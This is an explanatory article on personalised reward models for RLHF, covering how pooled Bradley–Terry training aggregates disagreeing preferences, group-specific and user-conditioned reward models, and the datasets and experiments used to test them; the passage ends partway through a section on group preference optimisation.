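# Conditioning a reward model on whose preferences count

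## What does a single reward model learn when people disagree?

A reward model is a neural network that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. Developers train it to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. It is a central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a language model that only continues text into an assistant. RLHF needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers use the reward model's scores instead.

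Reward models are usually pooled, meaning that they are trained on everyone's judgements together, without information about who made them, and give each response a single score even when people disagree about it. Some researchers instead add an input, called a condition, that specifies whose preferences apply. The condition can be a group label, a user ID, a written description, a record of past choices or a vector inferred from those choices. Whether it is worth adding depends on what pooling loses, much of which can be derived theoretically.

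### From comparisons to a policy

A reward model is trained on comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had hired labelers compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They took a language model that could already summarize, added an output layer that returned a single number, and trained it to predict which summary the labeler had picked.

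The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B, given prompt x, depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that a person picks A, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds of picking A. The training loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice the person made. The loss is 0.105 if that probability was 90% and 2.303 if it was 10%. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss.

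This formula depends only on the gap between two scores. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that scores of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0. The gap measures how reliably people choose A, not how much the choice matters to them.

The reward model then shapes the policy, the model that writes the responses. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning to raise

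R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the policy, π₀ is the model before this training, and β sets the price of drifting away from it. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned. A policy that maximises this quantity exactly multiplies the original odds of writing A over B by e^(gap/β), so a small β turns a modest gap into a near certainty.

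### Two groups, one score

Suppose people in two groups choose between responses A and B to the same prompt. The larger group makes up 70% of the population, and each person in it picks A with probability 0.9. The smaller group makes up the other 30%, and each person in it picks A with probability 0.2. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), pooled training targets the choice probability of the population as a whole, which here is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

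| | Chance of picking A | Reward gap, A minus B | Loss with the group's own gap | Loss with the pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group (70%) | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.451 |
| Smaller group (30%) | 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.500 | 1.011 |
| Everyone | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.378 | 0.619 |

The pooled gap of 0.80 is too small for the larger group and has the wrong sign for the smaller one. The smaller group's loss is 1.011, which is worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50/50. Conditioning the model on the group lowers the average loss from about 0.619 to 0.378.

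No pooled model can eliminate that difference. It must assign a single probability q to the pair, so its loss is −0.69 log q − 0.31 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.69. A larger network or more comparisons would not change that minimum. The missing 0.241 is the information that group membership carries about the choice, which a pooled model has no access to. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *MiCRo*. When preferences come from a mixture of groups, a single Bradley–Terry model has some error whatever reward function it uses, and their lower bound on that error grows with the variance of the reward gaps across groups.

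Accuracy is a cruder measure but shows the same pattern. The pooled model always favours A, so it matches 69% of all judgements but only 20% of the smaller group's. Giving the model the group label raises these figures to 87% and 80%.

The policy makes the imbalance much worse when β is small. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write either response. With β = 1, the pooled reward gives odds of 2.2 to 1 for A, the same as the split of votes. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 3,000 to 1. At that same β, the smaller group's own reward would have given odds of roughly a million to one for B.

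### The voting rule inside the loss

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator had in mind. They proved that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average win rate against the others. With more than two responses, the model therefore may not side with the larger group. The proof assumes unlimited data, uniformly random pairs and a model that can give each response any score.

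Minimising the loss makes a response's predicted win rates, summed over all opponents, match the same sum in the data, apart from a small correction for regularisation (a penalty on large scores that guarantees a unique solution). Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so the response with more wins in total must end up with the higher score.

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other head-to-head. Its average win rate is 0.60. B wins 40% of the time against A and always against C, an average of 0.70, so the pooled model scores B highest. Without C in the data, A scores highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda, though one could defend the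 outcome here, since B is everyone's first or second choice. It is harder to defend an order of A and B that depends on whether somebody happened to include C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which a response matters much more to some people than to others. A company asks users of a college admissions chatbot whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and would rather read something else. Say that 80% are, and that each of them loses one unit of benefit from seeing the information, while each low-income student gains twenty. The average benefit is then +3.2 per user, but the information wins only 20% of comparisons, and the reward model is trained only on comparisons. The pooled ranking agrees with average benefit when the variation from hidden context has the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for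 every response. It can fail to agree when one response matters enormously to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can recover average benefit from comparisons alone in every case.

The theorem describes an idealised limit, and later work qualifies it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities and select a Condorcet winner if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This assumption is plausible, since many preference datasets have only one annotator per prompt. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* relays a different caution from Dai and Fleisig, that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model's possible responses are practically endless and the data change as the model does. Still, any training objective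 for a pooled model amounts to some rule for combining people's preferences, and it is up to whoever deploys the model to decide which rule is right.

### Modelling the spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, distributional preference learning, in which the model returns a distribution of rewards for each response in place of one number. In the mean-and-variance version the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance of preferring A is

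Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A categorical version spreads probability over a grid of evenly spaced reward values. One pair alone cannot pin down the spread: a gap of 0.5 with a combined spread of 1 and a gap of 5 with a combined spread of 10 both predict about 69%. The estimate comes from how the choices fit together across many comparisons.

From the fitted distributions they computed r², the share of the variation in reward that the text accounts for, and used the remainder as a measure of hidden context. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and they withheld the criterion from the model. The mean-and-variance model gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two combined.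 The lower combined value shows that the method detected the conflict between the two criteria without labels for them.

The spread can also help choose responses. On jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. Ranking responses by the first percentile of the categorical distribution, which reflects how badly a response might score, cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without this ranking, the same categorical model did worse than the ordinary one, at 32.1%, so the benefit came from avoiding contested responses.

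Avoiding contested responses doesn't help someone who wants one of them. In the 70/30 example, distributional preference learning can detect that the rewards of A and B vary, but it makes the same prediction for members of both groups. Poddar and colleagues tested this with two simulated users, keeping only the pairs on which the users had opposite preferences. The pooled model predicted 49.8% of choices correctly, and the mean-and-variance or categorical alternative predicted 49.6%. No method that isn't conditioned on the user could do much better on such data, because any ranking that is right for one user is wrong for the other.

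### Disagreement or inconsistency?

Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context to include a person's own errors and lapses. A wide spread of scores can therefore mean that people want different things or that each person answers inconsistently. Conditioning the reward model on whose preferences count helps only with disagreement between people.

If every person in a second population picked A with probability 0.69, its anonymous comparisons would look the same as the 70/30 population's. But the group label would not help predict choices, and the loss would stay at 0.619 whatever the model received. Asking each person twice would distinguish the populations. If the two answers are independent, people in the 70/30 population repeat their choice 78% of the time on average, against 57% in the uniform one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result of this kind by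 Qin and colleagues: pairwise choices from a mixed set of annotators cannot identify the hidden distribution of preferences, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary. A ranking of three contains several choices by the same person, whereas an anonymous comparison contains only one.

Inconsistency and opposed values also affect a pooled reward model differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that annotators differ in attention and consistency as well as in values, and represents consistency by a multiplier on the reward gap. The multiplier is large for a careful annotator and near zero for one who clicks at random. If people share the same underlying reward and differ only in this multiplier, pooling distorts the sizes of the gaps. Given enough evenly spread comparisons, it still keeps the responses in the right order because no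 positive multiplier reverses a preference, whereas pooling people with opposed values can reverse the order.

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) use this distinction to bound the gain from conditioning. At most, conditioning can raise accuracy from that of the pooled model to the rate at which individual people are consistent with themselves. In the worked example, that is a rise from 69% to 87%, and no model can predict the last 13%. Preference datasets rarely contain repeated judgements, so they guess, by analogy with the reliability of survey questions, that real annotators' consistency is at most about 0.9. Simulated annotators are perfectly consistent by construction, which makes every conditioned design look better than it would with real people. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and that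 the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, but these rates don't distinguish differences in taste from carelessness.

### Adding a condition

The general form of a conditioned reward model is r(x, y, c), where x is the prompt, y the response and c the condition. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A, c) − r(x, B, c))

and the training loss keeps its shape. If c is the same for everyone, this is the pooled model again.

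Researchers have built c into the model in five main ways. The first is to fit a separate reward model to each group's or person's judgements and use c only to select which one to run. The second is a context-conditioned model, a single network that takes c as part of its input, for instance as a user ID in front of the prompt. The third is a multi-head model, which has several output layers on one shared network. In the closely related reward basis, each user has a personal set of weights on a few shared reward functions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) analyses this approach. The fourth is a mixture model, such as that of Shen and colleagues, which fits a few reward functions to unlabelled choices and estimates the share of judgements belonging to each. The fifth, which Poddar and colleagues developed, infers a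 latent user variable, an unobserved vector z, from some of a person's choices and then scores responses with r(x, y, z).

### The datasets

Much of the evidence on these designs comes from six datasets, three with judgements from real people and three with judgements from software.

| Dataset | Who judges | Size |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 real people from 75 countries | 8,011 conversations, 68,371 rated responses |
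| Community Alignment | 3,603 real people in five countries | 233,319 comparisons |
| TL;DR | Real, hired labelers | 64,832 comparisons in the original release |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users, each a weighted sum of ten reward models | 10,402 prompts with eight responses each |
| P-SOUPS | GPT-4 under instruction to apply one of six preferences | About 10,000 prompts |
| UltraFeedback-P | Two or four simulated users based on GPT-4 scores | About 4,000 pairs per user (two users) or 7,500 (four users) |

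*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations that participants had with 21 language models in late 2023, often about their values or a controversial subject. Participants rated the replies on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100, which they couldn't see. Each rating is linked to a detailed profile of the participant. All participants spoke English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people seldom judged the same response. The median participant supplied only 19 comparisons.

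That last figure comes from Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, who built Community Alignment partly to fix such gaps. Its median annotator made 67 comparisons, 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. (The same paper's survey of 15,000 people is a separate study.) They also raise a more serious problem with earlier datasets, which is that language models tend to give similar answers. In 60–80% of cases, four samples from one model included no response with traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. People cannot reveal a preference for a kind of response they are not shown. For Community Alignment, they prompted a model to write several deliberately different responses at once. In a test on PRISM's prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge,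 this change raised fine-tuned models' win rates at expressing a chosen set of values from near chance to around 70–90%. A weak result for conditioning on PRISM may therefore reflect the responses people were shown as much as the people themselves.

The TL;DR dataset from Stiennon and colleagues is real human data, but it covers a narrow task, and the researchers trained their labelers to agree with them.

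The simulated datasets have sharper disagreements. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) create any number of users by drawing random weights over ten existing reward models, but they do not claim to represent human behaviour faithfully. P-SOUPS, from *Personalized Soups* by Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), has opposed preferences on expertise, informativeness and style. On expertise, one preference is for answers a child could follow, and the other is for answers only a specialist could. Poddar and colleagues built UltraFeedback-P from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 scored 255,864 responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Each simulated user cares about only one of these scores. The two-user version keeps only pairs on which the helpfulness user and the honesty user disagree.

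How much a reward model can gain from conditioning on the user varies greatly between datasets. Dong and colleagues measured disagreement in their own versions of three datasets, with six users for P-SOUPS, eight for PersonalLLM and the five most active annotators for TL;DR. At least 30% of users disagreed with the majority on 98% of P-SOUPS pairs, 27% of TL;DR pairs and 16% of PersonalLLM pairs. A majority vote matches each TL;DR annotator's own choices 81–87% of the time, so a conditioned model can add little there. On P-SOUPS, it matches each user's choices only 51–59% of the time, which is barely better than chance. The range is widest on PersonalLLM, from 93% for the user closest to the majority to 33% for the user furthest from it.

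## What is gained and lost by training a separate reward model for each group?

Training separate models is the most direct way to condition a reward model, and the idea is older than language-model assistants. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which one feature predicts the right label perfectly for the majority and exactly the wrong label for the minority. The most accurate linear classifier that ignores group membership gets the whole majority right and the whole minority wrong. Adding group membership as another feature doesn't fix this, because the classifier still gives the first feature the same weight for everyone. Training a separate classifier for each group eliminates the errors because each can weight that feature differently.

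### Three ways to build them

The first option is to train each group's reward model from scratch, except that it starts from a pretrained language model, because no group supplies enough judgements to train a network to process language. The developer adds a new scoring layer and trains the model only on that group's comparisons.

Alternatively, the developer can fine-tune a pooled reward model by continuing its training on one group's comparisons. The fine-tuned model keeps what the pooled model learned unless the group's data contradict it. This helps with preferences nearly everyone shares, such as a liking for answers that address the question, but hurts when the group disagrees with the majority about something its comparisons rarely cover.

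Freezing one model and training a small adapter for each group takes the fewest resources. The usual method, from *LoRA* (2021), replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only the thin matrices B and A. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank (the shared inner dimension of B and A) of 8, B and A together have only 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536. On GPT-3, a rank of 4 cut the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A server can keep the large model in memory and swap adapters as requests arrive.

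### Ten groups or a thousand users

Suppose 1,000 people supply judgements, and the developer wants either one model for each of ten equal groups or one for each person. *κ-LoRA* (2026) lists Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, at 12.9 GB on disk, and a large adapter for it (rank 128) at 1.2 GB. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026), Sui, Malla and colleagues tested much smaller private adapters, with 4.19 million parameters each, or 8.4 MB at two bytes per parameter. The table's data figures use the median number of comparisons per person in Community Alignment (67) and PRISM (19).

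| | One pooled model | 10 group models | 1,000 user models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, full copies | 12.9 GB | 129 GB | 12.9 TB |
| Storage, one frozen model and large adapters | – | 25 GB | 1.2 TB |
| Storage, one frozen model and small adapters | – | 12.9 GB | 21 GB |
| Comparisons per model at 67 per person | 67,000 | 6,700 | 67 |
| Comparisons per model at 19 per person | 19,000 | 1,900 | 19 |

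Adapters largely solve the storage problem, but they do nothing about the shortage of data. The TL;DR reward model used about 65,000 comparisons for a single narrow task. Collecting that many for each of ten groups would take 650,000 comparisons, and doing so for each of 1,000 users would take 65 million.

Researchers who train a model per person tend to pick people with unusually long records. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) describes adapters of about 4.6 million parameters for only the 30 users with the most data, who had up to 3,000 samples each. The training score was a response's word overlap with the reference text, not a person's judgement. With ordinary records, individual estimates are poor. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports stable differences in how much weight PRISM participants gave to features such as length, but a median of six conversations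 was too few to estimate each person's weights well.

Whether a separate model is worth the loss of data depends on how much the group's preferences differ from everyone else's. Suppose the pooled model has learned exactly that the earlier population picks A over B 69% of the time. For a group that picks A 20% of the time, the pooled estimate has a squared error of 0.24. An estimate from n of the group's own judgements has an expected squared error of 0.16/n, so even one judgement does better on average. But for a group that picks A 65% of the time, the pooled error is only 0.0016, and the group needs 143 judgements of that pair to do better. A real reward model carries information from one pair to another, so the exact counts would differ, but the trade-off is the same.

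### What the split protects

Once the models are separate, one group's comparisons have no effect on another group's parameters. In the 70/30 example, the smaller group's model can learn a reward gap of −1.39 no matter how many people in the larger group prefer A. However, if a group's model is made by fine-tuning a pooled model or adding an adapter to it, it still starts from parameters that the majority shaped.

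The accuracy gained by training separate models depends on the single model they are compared with. *To Split or Not to Split* (2020) defines the benefit of splitting as the gain over a single model that is not given the group label. Dwork and colleagues' "cost of coupling" measures the gain over a single model that is given the label. In the worst case, this gain is at least 1/4 for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size, on a scale where a wrong prediction has a loss of 1. It is zero for decision trees of unlimited size, because such a tree can branch on the group first and then contain a complete separate tree for each. A large neural network given the label may do nearly as well as separate networks, so outperforming a pooled model without the label is not enough to show that a group needs its own network.

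### Relearning, labels and overlaps

Separate models also have to relearn what people have in common. Sui and colleagues measured this overlap in adapters trained independently for different users. In their tests, 32 directions from one set of users' adapters, 0.8% of the available dimensions, captured 54–68% of the squared size of other users' updates, compared with 0.78% for random directions. The adapters personalised text classification and generation rather than reward scores, but reward models probably have at least as much in common, since most people dislike the same garbled or irrelevant answers.

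At deployment, every user needs a group label. Someone who belongs to two groups gets two scores and no rule for combining them, and someone who belongs to none has to use the pooled model. Making a group for each combination leaves little data for each model. Ten countries, five age bands and two genders make 100 groups, so 1,000 people would be split into groups with an average of ten members. At PRISM's median of 19 comparisons per person, that is 190 comparisons per group. Dwork and colleagues suggested transfer learning, in which each group's model also learns from other groups' data, but they acknowledged that it isn't clear which intersections to consider or how far to subdivide. They also warned that some jurisdictions prohibit using different models for protected groups in tasks such as hiring.

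Merging small groups can also let one group dominate the reward model. Kirk and colleagues reported that 94% of PRISM's Middle Eastern participants were from Israel, so a "Middle East" reward model trained on PRISM would mainly reflect the preferences of Israeli participants.

### A group model is a pooled model

Each group's reward model still pools its members' preferences, so in theory it ranks responses by Borda count among those members. Anyone who disagrees with most of their group is in the same position as someone who disagrees with most people under a single reward model for everyone.

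Suppose the 70/30 population lives in two countries of equal size. People who usually pick A make up 80% of one country and 60% of the other. The first country's model learns that A wins 76% of the time, and the second's that A wins 62% of the time. Both models score A above B, which is wrong for everyone who usually picks B. Country does predict preference in this example, but it separates the two kinds of people poorly, so the average loss falls only from 0.619 to 0.608, about 5% of the reduction that a perfect label would bring.

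Real countries look more like this than like two opposed blocs. Zhang and colleagues showed people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India responses written to express traditional or secular values, or to stress either security or self-expression. In each country's nationally representative sample, a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of these values. Kirk and colleagues calculated that American participants would choose their country's most popular language model only 45% of the time if they saw it alongside three random others.

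Other labels have the same weakness to different degrees. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) measured how far a language model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. A developer who split users by ethnicity because the data happened to include it would miss most of the differences between age groups.

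In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) ran a more demanding test on 5,002 people who had labelled online comments as toxic or not. Their network had an output layer for each person, and they added layers shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random. The real groups did no better than the random ones, and neither significantly improved on the network without group layers. Because the network already learned from each person's own labels, this suggests that demographics add little once those labels are available. Demographics could still help a pooled model, which doesn't learn from each person separately. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that written descriptions of people's values carry more information about their ratings than demographics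 do.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* against using predefined groups at all, since people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, adds that modelling people through demographic groups can make the boundaries between groups more rigid and obscure the variation within them.

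### Seven country models

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent trial of group reward models in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*. They used PRISM to train models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out the US and the UK, which they treated as representing majority opinion, and countries with too few participants. Each country's model began as a copy of a public reward model, either a small one from the OpenAssistant project or the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The same public model served as the "global" reference for selecting training data.

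The selection has two steps. For each comparison, let y⁺ be the response the participant preferred and y⁻ the other one. The filter keeps the comparison only if the global model's probability for the participant's choice is below a threshold τ:

σ(r_global(x, y⁺) − r_global(x, y⁻)) < τ

With τ = 0.5, this keeps only disagreements with the global model. The second step multiplies each remaining comparison's loss by a weight:

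W = min(exp((r_global(x, y⁺) − r_global(x, y⁻)) / β), 1)

With β = 1, a comparison in which the global model scores the rejected response 0.28 higher than the chosen one has a weight of 0.76. At a gap of 1.4 the weight is 0.25, and at 6.25 it is 0.002. The filter discards pairs in which the global model scores the chosen response clearly higher, and the weighting reduces the influence of those in which it scores the rejected response much higher, so training concentrates on pairs whose two responses get similar scores from the global model.

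Oh and colleagues held out 15% of each country's participants for testing. These are the average accuracies over the seven countries with the OpenAssistant model:

| Training on the country's data | All test pairs | Pairs on which the participant and the global model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% by definition |
| All comparisons, equally weighted | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
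| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weighting, default settings | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filter and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Most of the accuracy gain comes from having a separate model for each country. On average, ordinary fine-tuning adds 3.6 points, and the tuned filter and weighting add another 1.3. Results differed widely between countries, with ordinary fine-tuning raising accuracy by 9.3 points for Mexico but lowering it by 2.3 for South Africa.

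The filter failed on its own. The two accuracy figures imply that the filtered models were right on only about 36% of the pairs that the global model had got right. In every comparison they trained on, the response with the higher global score had lost, so the easiest thing to learn was to reverse the global model's rankings. Adding the weights recovered most of the lost accuracy. The choice of comparisons did matter, since a random subset of the same size, with the same weighting, reached 60.3%, compared with 63.7% for the filtered one.

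The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning may not be real. Oh and colleagues appear to have tuned τ and β on the same participants they used for testing, which would inflate the tuned result. A country needed only slightly more than 20 participants to qualify, so 15% of a country's participants could be as few as three people. With Tülu 3, the benefit almost disappeared. The global model scored 62.6%, ordinary fine-tuning 62.9%, weighting alone 63.0%, and the filter and weighting together 61.4%.

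They also tested the OpenAssistant models on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in each country. They scored every answer option with the reward model and measured how closely the scores matched the real distribution, with 100 as a perfect match. The average match rose from 83.0 for the global model to 89.7 for the country models. This average covers only Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada, which they selected partly because the method had done best there on PRISM. Australia's result fell slightly, from 82.1 to 81.8, while the other three rose to about 92. The comparison did not include ordinary country fine-tuning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the filter. The three nearly identical results might also reflect a general change in how widely the models spread their scores across the answer options, rather than anything specific to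 each country. Testing the Chilean model against Mexican answers would help show whether the improvement is country-specific.

### Whose preferences survive the filter?

Oh and colleagues call the comparisons that contradict the global model "true country-specific" preferences, but caution that this is only an operational definition and does not capture authentic cultural values. One comparison that the filter kept shows why the caution is necessary. A Canadian asked whether they were too old to start learning Japanese. The preferred response answered the question, while the rejected one began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as if the language model were another learner. The global model strongly favoured the rejected response. Preferring the response that answers the question is hardly specific to Canadians, so the example looks more like a mistake by the global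 model.

A preference is specific to a country only if people elsewhere don't share it, and the filter doesn't check this. It compares a few participants with one piece of software, so the result depends on which software is used. For the same opinions, the filter kept about half of the comparisons with OpenAssistant as the reference and about a third with Tülu 3. The filter also removes the preferences a country shares with the rest of the world, which are a large part of what its people want from an assistant.

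The tuned version partly departs from the original idea. Its threshold of 0.7 admits comparisons on which the global model mildly favors the participant's choice, and these make up about 30% of the data it keeps. The resulting models match the participant's choice on only 28.7% of disagreements, barely more than after ordinary fine-tuning. Oh and colleagues regard this limited change as a safeguard, since strong disagreement can come from careless ratings or harmful views. Some of the most divergent examples do involve malformed text, including a reply about cheesecake that turns into computer code. But a sincere conviction that most of the world rejects would get the same tiny weight as an accidental click.

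## How can one reward model be told whose preferences to apply?

In a context-conditioned model, r(x, y, c), everyone's comparisons train the same parameters, so the model can learn shared preferences once and use the condition c to account for where they differ.

Conditioning only helps if the condition c interacts with the response. Suppose training produced a reward of the form r(x, y) + h(x, c), in which c raises or lowers the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount. Predictions depend only on the gap r(x, A, c) − r(x, B, c), where the two h terms cancel, so the model would predict exactly what a pooled model does. Dwork and colleagues' linear classifier failed for much the same reason when it received group membership as an extra feature. A neural network can represent an interaction, such as a bonus for short answers that applies only to some users, but it has to learn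 that interaction from the data.

Researchers have mainly tried four kinds of conditioning input: a demographic description, a vector learned for each user ID, examples of the user's past choices, and a written summary of the user.

### Demographic descriptions

The simplest way to tell a reward model whose preferences to apply is to put a sentence about the user before the prompt. A developer can do this with any existing reward model, without training. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested this on seven public reward models with OpinionQA, a set of US survey questions with answers broken down by demographic group. Elle scored every answer option, converted the scores into a probability distribution, and measured how close it was to the group's real answers. Elle then added one of three prompts: a short biography ("I was born as a female"), an instruction to answer as a member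 of the group, or a survey-style question and answer that stated the trait.

The prompts had little effect, with effect sizes of 0.086, 0.148 and 0.064 respectively, and most models came closer to a group's answers without a prompt than with one. Elle also used StereoSet, which pairs a sentence about a person with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an irrelevant continuation. Of five models tested, two became more likely to reward the stereotype when the prompt named a group, one became less likely, and two barely changed.

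These were ordinary reward models that nobody had trained to use such descriptions, and most of the results date from 2024. The experiment therefore shows that adding a description doesn't turn a pooled model into a conditioned one, but training with descriptions might still work.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily make better use of demographics either. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict which of two replies a PRISM participant had preferred. Llama 3.3 70B was right 53.9% of the time with the participant's demographics and 54.4% without them. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B improved from 51.7% to 55.0% when given demographics.

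### A learned vector for each user

A user ID has no meaning in a pretrained language model, so training has to give it one. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called P-RLHF. A language model first converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector called an embedding. P-RLHF inserts a few extra vectors, which don't correspond to any words, in front of the prompt's embeddings. Training adjusts these vectors along with the model's other parameters.

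In the simplest version, user i's vectors are e_i = e_0 + o_i, where e_0 is common to everyone and o_i is a personal offset. The more economical version builds them from a shared bank:

e_i = V · w_i

V contains K components, each a block of vectors, and w_i is a list of K weights for user i. If every w_i has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the users fall into K clusters. With other weights, each user is a blend of the components. For 1,500 users, each with ten vectors of 4,096 numbers, separate offsets would take about 61 million parameters. Sharing K = 10 components takes about 410,000, plus 15,000 for the weights. If the user also supplies a written description, the description's ordinary embeddings follow the learned ones.

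Li and colleagues mainly use P-RLHF with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO reads a reward off the policy's own probabilities:

r(x, y, u) = β log[π(y|x, u) / π₀(y|x)]

Here u is the user, and π₀ is again the model before this training. For a comparison in which user u preferred y⁺ to y⁻, let Δ(u) = r(x, y⁺, u) − r(x, y⁻, u). The loss is

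−α log σ(Δ(u)) − (1 − α) log σ(Δ(0))

where 0 stands for a generic user whose vectors are e_0. Each comparison therefore counts twice, once with the person's own vectors and once with the generic ones, and α sets the balance. Li and colleagues used α = 0.5 in their main simulated experiments. In the 70/30 example, a network flexible enough to minimise both terms would learn reward gaps of 2.20 and −1.39 for the two kinds of user and 0.80 for the generic user. In effect, it contains a pooled model.

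A new user gets that pooled model, because their ID maps to e_0. If they have written a description, the model combines it with e_0. To get personal vectors, they would have to supply choices and the developer would have to do more training.

Li and colleagues tested the mechanism on the ten TL;DR labelers with the most comparisons. They replaced the real judgements with simulated ones, in which seven labelers always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. These are the percentages of choices that each model predicted correctly:

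| | Majority (7 labelers) | Minority (3 labelers) | Labelers not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 74.8% | 25.1% | 55.4% |
| P-RLHF, personal offsets | 89.3% | 94.4% | 55.3% |
| P-RLHF, shared bank (K = 5) | 89.2% | 94.8% | 54.6% |

The vectors can clearly encode a preference, but the task was easy. Each labeler supplied about 2,300 comparisons on average, over 100 times the PRISM median, and all of them reflected the same simple rule. The policy also wrote empty summaries for the three minority labelers, although the training data contained none. Li and colleagues count this as correct because someone who always picks the shorter text would in theory pick no text at all, but it would be a failure for a real person who likes brevity.

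In the PRISM test of P-RLHF, GPT-4o played the participants and judged the responses. P-RLHF matched or beat pooled DPO in 62–66% of 76 conversation turns, with both models given the participants' written information. With so few turns, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Half of the 20 participants weren't in the training data and had only the generic vectors, so personal vectors can't explain any gain for them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried the method with 530 real participants in *PRISM-X* and found it only marginally better than pooled training.

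### Examples of past choices

A reward model can be conditioned directly on the past choices of a user or group, so a new user or group needs no training run. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) adds a small transformer (the type of network that language models use) that predicts a group's preferences from a few examples.

Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is the average of the language model's embeddings for a prompt and response, and y is a number for how much the group likes that response. The embeddings keep the input short because each example needs only one position. The transformer receives some examples with their y values and others with y set to zero, and predicts the missing y values. It receives no position information, so the order of the examples doesn't matter. A mask lets each prediction use the examples with known y values but not the other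 examples with missing ones.

Training repeats the same exercise over many groups:

1. Pick a group at random, with n examples in total.
2. Pick a number m at random and reveal the y values of m examples.
3. Predict the other n − m values and adjust the transformer to make the true ones more probable.

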